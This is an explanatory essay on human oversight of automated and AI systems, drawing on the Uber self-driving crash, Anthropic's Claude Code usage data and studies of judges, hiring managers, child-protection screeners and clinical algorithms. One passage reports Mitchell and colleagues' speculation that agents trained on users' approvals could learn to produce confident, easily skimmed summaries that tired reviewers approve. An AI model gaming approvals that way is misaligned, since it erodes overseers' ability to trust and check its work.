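Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms and the operator could take control if the danger was real. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether, and by then it was too late to do so. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

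The design therefore relied on the operator to handle the emergency, with a fifth of a second's warning. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have seen the danger early enough to have two to four seconds to start responding, and it gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed at least three weeks' training, driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and earned an award for her performance.

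Tempe is an imperfect example of attention fading during a long watch, because the programme was already streaming when the operator left the garage, and her phone use broke a company rule. The investigators nevertheless treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inadequate monitoring that tends to develop when a system seldom fails. They also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

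Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It had installed cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though earlier checks had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule. About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second operator from each car so that it could run more cars. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop and could also spot hazards or remind the driver to watch the road. The remaining operator then had to record these events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

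An attentive person could probably have prevented this crash. But Uber needed its operator to stay attentive for whole shifts, and it had removed or neglected most of the safeguards that might have kept her attentive or made up for a lapse.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

Uber's operators each watched one car. A company that wants to save labour needs each supervisor to cover many systems, which is possible if the supervisor only responds to requests for help. The time this takes is easy to calculate:

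Occupied minutes per hour = systems supervised × requests per system per hour × minutes per request

Suppose each vehicle in a fleet needs three minutes of a person's help every two hours. Forty vehicles then need help 20 times an hour, which takes up all 60 minutes of that person's time. Twenty vehicles take up 30 minutes.

It might seem that one person could just about manage forty vehicles, but requests don't arrive at neat intervals. Some come while the person is still dealing with the last one, and a person with no spare time never catches up, so the queue keeps growing. If requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and each takes exactly *m* minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as

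*m* × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)),

where *u* is the share of the hour that the person is occupied. With twenty vehicles, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is 1.5 minutes. Thirty vehicles raise it to 4.5 minutes and thirty-six to 13.5 minutes. The formula somewhat overstates the longer waits, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, but waits still rise steeply well before the hour is full.

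A team that shares one queue does better than the same people with separate fleets, because anyone who is free can take the next request. Sharing doesn't help much when the requests have a common cause. A power cut that turns off traffic lights across a city could make hundreds of vehicles ask for help within minutes, and an average over ordinary days doesn't predict how long they would wait.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. If every vehicle were on the road and needed as much help as in the example above, each agent would have about 64 minutes of work an hour. Agents would be busy half the time if each vehicle needed an average of 42 seconds of help an hour. Vehicles on the road could need somewhat more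 than that, because some of the fleet will be charging or parked at any moment.

Waymo's remote agents respond when a car's software requests help with an unclear situation, and the car continues to drive itself. The agents do not have to stare at a display where nothing happens, since they only need to look when a request arrives. But they can only help with trouble that the software recognises. Uber's software in Tempe did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, so a remote agent could not have helped. A company that advertises a high ratio of cars to agents is showing that its software seldom requests help, but the software may need help more often than that.

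### From approving steps to watching an agent

Users of AI agents can choose between the two roles for each task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking.

People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that last until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

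Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

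The data give some support to the first claim and much less to the second. Interruptions show that people are paying some attention, but not how many of the agent's errors they catch. Common reasons for interrupting included supplying missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), and the user already having enough help to continue alone (7%). Anthropic used Claude to sort these reasons and did not measure how many wrong actions went through without an interruption.

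Experience may not have caused the change in people's behaviour, either. Users who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after twenty. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some new users may not have changed the default setting yet. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Nobody can run a similar test to check whether a loan application was rightly refused.

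Other users of Anthropic's models, who build their own agents, show a similar pattern. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, since the classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People are less involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably harder to spot. But Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes unworkable when there are many steps.

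The agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. As with the robotaxis, this helps only when the system detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about experienced users. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced developers who had adopted shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts would be compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a developer can interrupt an agent whenever it looks stuck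 and still not read most of its work.

### Does supervision wear away skill?

People who hand work over to a system may also become less able to judge it or take over from it. Bainbridge argued that manual control skills fade without practice, particularly the timing and strength of actions. People also have trouble recalling knowledge they seldom use, and they need practice and feedback to acquire it in the first place. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would have no chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people so little practice.

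Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The paper reflects critically on examples and does not measure how much skill people lost.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured something close to it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks suspicious tissue during the examination, but doctors still carried out some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 1,443 unaided colonoscopies from the months before and after the AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

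A drop of six percentage points in samples of this size is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less certain because the study was observational. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second, and no group of centres continued without AI over the same months for comparison. A few months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none, a habit they could perhaps reverse quickly. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to keep working without AI and later compare how well both groups perform unaided.

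The doctors in Poland also used the AI in their own examinations rather than supervising it from outside, so the study is only indirect evidence about supervisors. If using a tool part of the time can weaken a doctor's unaided performance, a supervisor who never does the underlying work might lose more skill, but no study of this in supervisors is available.

How much a loss of unaided skill matters also depends on what the skill is for. If AI-assisted doctors find more growths than unaided doctors, as in the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviewed, a hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI is always available. But it can't accept that loss if it also relies on those doctors to notice what the AI misses, because they need their unaided skill to do that.

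Mitchell and colleagues extend this to a general argument about agents. Good oversight requires critical judgement, knowledge of the field and an understanding of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities by doing the work, and agents leave them less of it to do. In short, they claim that oversight degrades the overseer. They also suggest that the agents could get worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, and tired users approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim, the agents would learn to produce more of them.

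Much of the evidence that current agents erode the skills needed for oversight concerns the use of AI in general. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is described as initial evidence, and the essay writers were not overseeing an AI system. The possible feedback loop is inferred from how developers train models rather than from observation. The erosion of skills is plausible, but the stronger claim that overseeing itself causes it remains largely untested.

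They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's figures at least suggest that people change their methods with experience.

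### During operation, afterwards and in advance

Only supervision during operation can stop a particular wrong output before it does harm, but the supervisor must be attentive and quick enough. How hard this is depends on the time available. The operator in Tempe had a few seconds. If an insurer waits two days before sending out refusals, its supervisor has two days to find a wrong one, and the insurer can often still pay the claim if she misses it.

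Supervision after the fact comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, but it can keep the harm from happening again. Supervisors can choose when to look, so they do not have to keep constant watch, and they can compare many cases at once. The NTSB noted that regular review of Uber's camera recordings could have revealed operators' phone use and helped managers coach them to stay attentive. How much harm such reviews prevent depends on how often they happen. If a system decides 1,000 claims a day and starts wrongly refusing 1% of them just after a monthly audit, about 300 people will receive wrong refusals before the next audit.

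Limits set in advance can work when nobody is watching. When Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, but it also capped the speed at 25 mph, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own software brake hard even when this could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a revised version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

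Such limits protect only against failures that somebody has foreseen and acted on. Uber had foreseen this one, since it trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. But the car's software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

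## When does the power to override improve the outcome?

A reviewer who agrees with every output corrects none of the system's errors. People in either role improve decisions mainly by overriding the system, and an insurer that uses AI to decide claims can let its staff do this in four ways.

| Override | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one output | A reviewer pays a claim that the system was about to refuse | One claim, before the customer hears |
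| Reversing a past decision | An appeals officer pays a claim that the system refused last month | One claim, after the customer has gone without the money |
| Altering a threshold | A manager raises the fraud score at which the system refuses claims from 80 to 85 | Every later claim that scores between the two |
| Stopping the system | A supervisor suspends automated decisions after a faulty update | Every claim until the system restarts |

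A mistaken override can affect every case it applies to. A reviewer who misjudges one claim affects one customer, but a manager who picks a bad threshold can affect thousands. However, an audit is more likely to notice thousands of similar errors than a single one.

Staff may also change individual outputs when the threshold itself needs changing. A reviewer who keeps paying claims that scored 81 or 82 is in effect moving the threshold, but only for the customers whose files happen to reach her.

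### What a person needs in order to intervene

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. They allow that she can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of an admissions committee may only need to be free to disregard the AI's view of an applicant. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no causal power, and neither does a workplace that routinely ignores her objections.
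- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control** means that she can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may an alert person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** means that she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject well-ranked applicants of colour.

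On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An organisation that gives someone the job without the means to do it therefore has little ground to blame them afterwards. People seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one.

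The conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues keep the word vague on purpose because the answer differs between settings. An organisation that can count errors can define "sufficient" more exactly.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a system chooses between two options, such as paying a claim and refusing it, and both kinds of error cost the same. Let *p* be the share of its outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false override rate. Out of *N* outputs, *pN* are wrong, and the reviewers fix *hpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are right, and the reviewers spoil *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. The number of errors after review is therefore

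*pN* − *hpN* + *f*(1 − *p*)*N*,

which is lower than *pN* only if

*hp* > *f*(1 − *p*).

The power to override improves the outcome only if more than half of all overrides are right. This is hard when the system is accurate, because reviewers then have far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

Suppose an insurer's system decides 100,000 claims and gets 4,000 wrong. Its reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. The insurer could ask them to review every claim, or only 10,000 flagged claims that contain half the errors.

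| | Every claim | Flagged claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reviewed | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Right decisions reviewed | 96,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors fixed | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Errors created | 4,800 | 400 |
| Errors left among all 100,000 claims | 6,400 | 3,200 |

Reviewing every claim leaves the insurer with 60% more errors than reviewing none. Reviewing only the flagged claims fixes half as many errors as reviewing every claim, but leaves 800 fewer errors than reviewing none. At three minutes a claim, it also takes 500 hours instead of 5,000.

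The reviewers are equally good in both columns. The results differ because 4% of the claims they see are wrong in one case and 20% in the other. Solving the rule for *p* shows that these reviewers help only where the error rate exceeds *f*/(*h* + *f*), or about 7.7%. Alternatively, the insurer could keep full review if it got the reviewers' false override rate below 2.5%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers perform equally well on both sets of claims, which may not be true. Flagged claims may be harder to judge, but reviewers may also miss fewer of the errors among them because errors are more common there. The insurer also needs a system designed to find the risky claims. Nobody reviews the 2,000 errors outside the flagged set.

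The rule also shows why it is hard to improve on a system that outperforms its reviewer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors can tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, a doctor's mistakes are independent of the tool's, and she overrides it whenever she disagrees. She then corrects 80% of its errors and changes 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, she corrects 8 errors and introduces 18, so the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the same as her own.

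A person who always substitutes her own judgement helps only if she is more accurate than the system. A less accurate person can still help, but only by overriding selectively. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the share of its errors she corrects must be more than nine times the share of its correct outputs she overrides, so she should override only where she has strong evidence that the system is wrong.

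### When one error is worse than the other

A wrongful refusal may leave a family unable to pay for treatment, while a wrongful payment costs the insurer some money. Suppose a wrongful refusal is five times as bad. When a reviewer overrides a refusal, she either fixes a wrongful refusal or creates a wrongful payment, so reviewing refusals helps if

*hp* × cost of a wrongful refusal > *f*(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrongful payment,

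where *p*, *h* and *f* now describe refusals only. For the review of payments, the two costs change places.

With the error rate still at 4%, the catch rate at 60% and the false override rate at 5%, reviewers fix 24 wrongful refusals and create 48 wrongful payments for every 1,000 refusals they review. Since one wrongful refusal counts as five wrongful payments, this is a gain of 120 and a loss of 48, measured in wrongful payments. For every 1,000 payments they review, they fix 24 wrongful payments and create 48 wrongful refusals, a gain of 24 and a loss of 240 on the same measure. The insurer should therefore have them review refusals but not payments.

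The same costs determine when to override the system's decision on a single claim. A reviewer should pay a refused claim if the refusal has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. If that is true of most refusals with scores between 80 and 85, the manager should raise the threshold instead of leaving reviewers to overturn them one at a time.

People may disagree about these costs, and a reviewer who weighs them differently from the system's designers can look like a poor judge of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from a randomised trial of a risk score for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. It suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who released more people than recommended might have agreed with the score's predictions and disagreed only about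 how much risk justifies detention.

### Do overrides help in practice?

Organisations can rarely measure catch rates and false override rates in the field, because nobody learns what the rejected option would have led to. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem in a study of 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the 62 judges could override it. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

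The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released a large share of the people below any given risk score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved if released. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share. Holding that share fixed separates accuracy from leniency, so a judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but released more defendants would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

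On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These figures depend on the extrapolation. New arrests may also partly reflect where the police are looking, but the researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates.

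Overriding also went badly for hiring managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The study measured success by how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

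A manager made an exception when she hired one applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. The 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which green applicants had turned the job down. But the pattern held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. Managers also sometimes later hired people they had passed over. Those with green and yellow ratings stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for higher productivity either, since there was no sign that exceptions raised output per hour among the one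 in four hires with output data.

The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show that a firm should forbid all exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues also expect a manager's judgement to be worth more in complex, highly skilled jobs.

### When the system has the wrong facts

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in one important respect. They screen calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with help from a tool that condenses county records into a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault gave it wrong information about some families, often a zero where the family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and examine how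 screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The visits that followed supported their choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

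The results for scores that were too high are less clear. The tool marked the riskiest referrals for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a mark. They overrode 43% of the mistaken marks, but they also overrode 34% of all marks.

The difference looks less impressive under the break-even rule. Screeners overrode 34 of every 100 marks, and at least 17 of those overrides would have to be right to break even. If screeners caught 43% of mistaken marks, about 40 of every 100 marks would have to be mistaken to reach 17 correct overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the scoring errors as often mild, so the real share of mistaken marks was probably lower.

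However, this calculation treats the recalculated score as the truth, when it is only an estimate from records. A screener who has heard the call may have good reason not to investigate a family with a correctly calculated 19. The study shows that screeners could partly tell right scores from wrong ones, but not that their overrides did more good than harm overall.

The screeners could tell because they heard the calls, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recommends keeping the power to override for similar situations, in which the data contain errors or the case has unusual features. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether screeners who had never worked without the tool would have done as well.

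### Information, noise and prejudice

The number of overrides does not reveal whether they are any good. Hoffman and colleagues show why with a simple model, in which a manager hires the applicants who score highest on

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*.

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm and *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby or a trait she wrongly believes makes a good worker. The weight *k* runs from 0, for an unbiased manager, to 1, for a manager who considers only *b*. The manager cannot observe *a* directly, but an interview gives her a rough impression of it.

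A manager makes more exceptions if her impressions are accurate, because she knows things the test missed. She also makes more exceptions if *k* is high. The firm can tell these two explanations apart only by checking how the hires turn out. In these firms, managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, whereas they would have hired better ones if they had made exceptions purely because they were well informed.

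Angelova and colleagues looked for the same difference among judges. Judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who failed to beat it, and both groups did so for defendants who looked similar on the information the algorithm used. The researchers then built models to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they were evidently making good use of facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have done better by applying their usual habits consistently.

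The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the defendant's file. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and money. They were no more experienced than the others, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, the evidence that some judges make better use of extra information is only suggestive, because the sample is 62 judges.

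A court would struggle to let only its best judges override, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases each. Discouraging all judges from overriding may not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

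The evidence on race is mixed. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that racial gaps in release grew after the state introduced its risk tool. By contrast, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found the tool's own decisions in Allegheny County to be racially biased, and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

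The two child-protection findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the tool alone with screeners who had the tool, while the field experiment compared staff who had an algorithm with staff who didn't. People and tools can each correct some of the other's bias. But in Kentucky, the judges' selective overrides made the disparity worse.

### Why people leave the stop button alone

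Stopping a system is the most powerful override, but it can also be the most expensive. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a stop button that doesn't work from one that works but is unattractive to press, for example because it could halt a whole production line for no reason. If stopping is expensive enough, a supervisor may not press the button even when she has a reason to.

Suppose an insurer's system decides 1,000 claims a day, and its supervisor suspects that an update is making it refuse ten valid ones. The engineers can look for the fault whether or not the system is running. If the supervisor stops it and the insurer no longer employs enough people to decide the claims by hand, 1,000 customers will have to wait for a decision.

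If a day's delay is a fiftieth as bad for a customer as a wrongful refusal, stopping the system for a day does as much harm as 20 wrongful refusals but prevents only ten. The supervisor would be right to leave it running even if she were certain of the fault.

The supervisor would do better if she could stop only part of the system. Suppose the system refuses 100 claims a day, and she can hold those while the payments go out. The delay then does as much harm as two wrongful refusals, and one person can check the held claims in five hours, at three minutes each. If the fault has an even chance of being real, the held claims contain five wrongful refusals on average. A checker who catches 60% of them prevents three, which outweighs the harm of the delay, so the supervisor can justify acting on a suspicion too weak to justify a full stop. Sterz and colleagues mention other fallbacks, such as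 taking manual control or starting an emergency procedure that puts the system into a safe state.

A supervisor may also hesitate to stop the system even when the expected benefit of stopping outweighs the expected harm. People will notice the backlog at once and know that she caused it, but they won't see the wrongful refusals she prevented. Penalties for overriding would add to her reluctance. This argument is based on incentives, and showing how often supervisors hesitate would require records of real faults and how supervisors responded to them.

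Some systems are dangerous to switch off. If a supervisor switches off a faulty early-warning system in intensive care, nurses who rely on its alerts may miss a patient they would once have checked on. The hospital then needs staff who can still watch patients without the system. It can test for this with a drill on an ordinary day, hiding the alerts from the nurses but showing them to somebody who can step in.

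## Which faults lie in the data, where a reviewer of single cases cannot see them?

A faulty decision can be overridden only if someone notices the fault, and some faults are not visible in any single file. Suppose a lender's system approves 60% of applicants in one group and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants in another. A reviewer who opens a refusal from either group will find a low score and plausible reasons for it.

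To notice the gap, she would have to compare a large number of decisions. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *n* is the number of cases needed in each group and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5% of comparisons between groups that do not differ (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The lender therefore needs 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 cases in each group.

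A reviewer who handles 20 applications a day would take nearly eight weeks to see 770 of them, and no reviewer keeps such a tally from memory. Detecting a five-point gap in approval rates, 60% against 55%, takes about 1,530 cases in each group. In real data the groups would also differ in income and existing debts, so a gap in approvals is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

### What one file leaves out

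Several kinds of fault share this property of looking normal one case at a time.

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer sees in one file | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | A model predicts costs when the hospital wants to know who is ill | A plausible score | Comparing how ill patients with the same score are |
| Unrepresentative records | A developer trains a tool on city patients and sells it to rural clinics | A confident answer | Measuring accuracy at each site |
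| Mislabelled records | Annotators marked old bleeds as new ones | An answer that agrees with the labels | Fresh labels from independent experts |
| Broken data feed | A laboratory's results stop arriving and the software fills in normal values | A patient with normal results | Counting missing and repeated values each day |
| Drift | A recession changes which borrowers default | A score that meant something else last year | Tracking defaults at each score over time |
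| Selective outcomes | A lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid | A refusal that nothing contradicts | Accepting a few of them at random |

Reviewers can sometimes catch a broken data feed, as the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County did when they had the correct records at hand. A reviewer who sees only what the system received has nothing to compare it with. Many families have no history of referrals, so a false zero looks ordinary in a single case. The fault shows up when someone counts the zeros across cases and finds, for example, that their share has doubled overnight.

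Mislabelled records are hard to find because developers often use the same labels to measure accuracy. If 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a tool that is right 98% of the time will appear to be right about 93% of the time, and the lower figure might lead somebody to check the labels. But if the annotators always made the same mistake, a tool that learned it would appear to make no errors.

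### Medical costs in place of medical need

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year.

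At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust in the patients' dealings with doctors. Care that a patient needed but never received doesn't appear in an insurance claim, so an accurate prediction of costs understates how sick that patient is.

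Doctors took part in many of these decisions. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who were given information from the patients' records and considered whether the patients would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the actual enrolments with those produced by several rules simulated on the hospital's data.

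| How the hospital chooses the same number of patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| Sickest patients among those with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Sickest patients overall | 29.2% |

"Sickest" here means the highest predicted number of active chronic conditions. Doctors had the charts and could have favoured sicker patients among those with similar scores, which would have raised the share from 18.3% to 26.9%. Their actual choices raised it by about a tenth of that amount. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily arise by chance. The simulations also leave out administrative and personal factors that affect who enrols.

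A doctor could see that one patient was sicker than the score suggested. She would have had to compare patients with similar scores across many practices to learn that this happened more often to Black patients. She would also have missed ill patients who scored below the 55th percentile, since the software never referred them to her.

A supervisor could have missed the fault as well. The natural way to check software that predicts costs is to compare predicted costs with actual ones, and by that measure the product treated Black and white patients alike. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An industry evaluation of ten such products had also measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs. A supervisor who looks across thousands of cases can discover that the software predicts the wrong thing only if somebody measures the outcome the organisation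 cares about.

Whether cost was the wrong target depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of that purpose, and a model trained to predict illness is somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for a model trained on cost. But 26.7% of the patients in its top group were Black, against 14.1% for the cost model. The researchers also note that these programmes mainly prevent acute crises and do not reduce costs overall, which weakens the case for predicting total cost.

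### A sepsis alarm that came after the doctors

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

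Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Much of the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy came from how Epic defined the sepsis cases it was trained to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified those cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

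Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
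| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues counted an order for a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment, although a doctor may order either without being sure of sepsis. The last row may therefore slightly understate the model's performance. That row still matters most to a hospital, because an alert is most useful when nobody has yet thought of sepsis.

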